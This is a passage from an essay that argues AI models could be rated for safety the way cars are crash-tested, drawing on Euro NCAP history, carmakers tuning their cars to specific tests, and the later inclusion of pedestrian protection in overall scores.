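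People also tend to offer more in hypothetical purchases than they pay in real ones. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), by Janice Tsai and colleagues, participants spending real money paid about 60 cents extra on a $15 purchase, or about 4%, to use a shop that protected their privacy better. They paid this premium only when the search results displayed a clear privacy rating. A similar premium on $10 billion of sales would earn an AI developer an extra $400 million, if its customers could recognise the difference as easily.

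### What can crash-test ratings teach AI developers?

The car market is the best-documented example of a market where buyers can recognise safety. Euro NCAP, a body backed by European governments and motoring organisations, published its first crash-test ratings in 1997. Carmakers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo did so within months. The Rover 100, an old design that earned only one star, lost so many buyers that Rover stopped making it by the end of 1997 or soon after.

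The ratings also correspond to injury risk in real crashes. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall (2002) compared pairs of cars that had hit each other. The risk of serious or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating. Comparing cars in the same crash deals with the objection that careful people buy safer cars and have milder accidents. It can't show how much of the improvement in safety the ratings caused, since laws and engineering were also advancing.

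Carmakers also designed cars to pass specific crash tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, began crashing the driver's front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one would have earned a good rating. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too, and manufacturers improved it. AI developers could specialise in a published test in the same way, and changing a few lines of training data is easier than redesigning a car, so an AI rating would need new, secret questions for every round.

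The most useful lesson for frontier models comes from how car safety ratings treated pedestrians. Euro NCAP tested pedestrian protection from the beginning but rated it separately. Manufacturers improved the protection of drivers and passengers much faster, because those were the people buying the cars. European law then set minimum standards for pedestrian protection in new designs from 2005, and in 2009 Euro NCAP made the pedestrian result part of a car's overall score, so a carmaker could no longer earn five stars by protecting only its customers. A rating system for AI models could apply the same rule, so that a model that is reliable for the hospital that buys it would not get the top mark if a stranger could easily turn it into a weapon.
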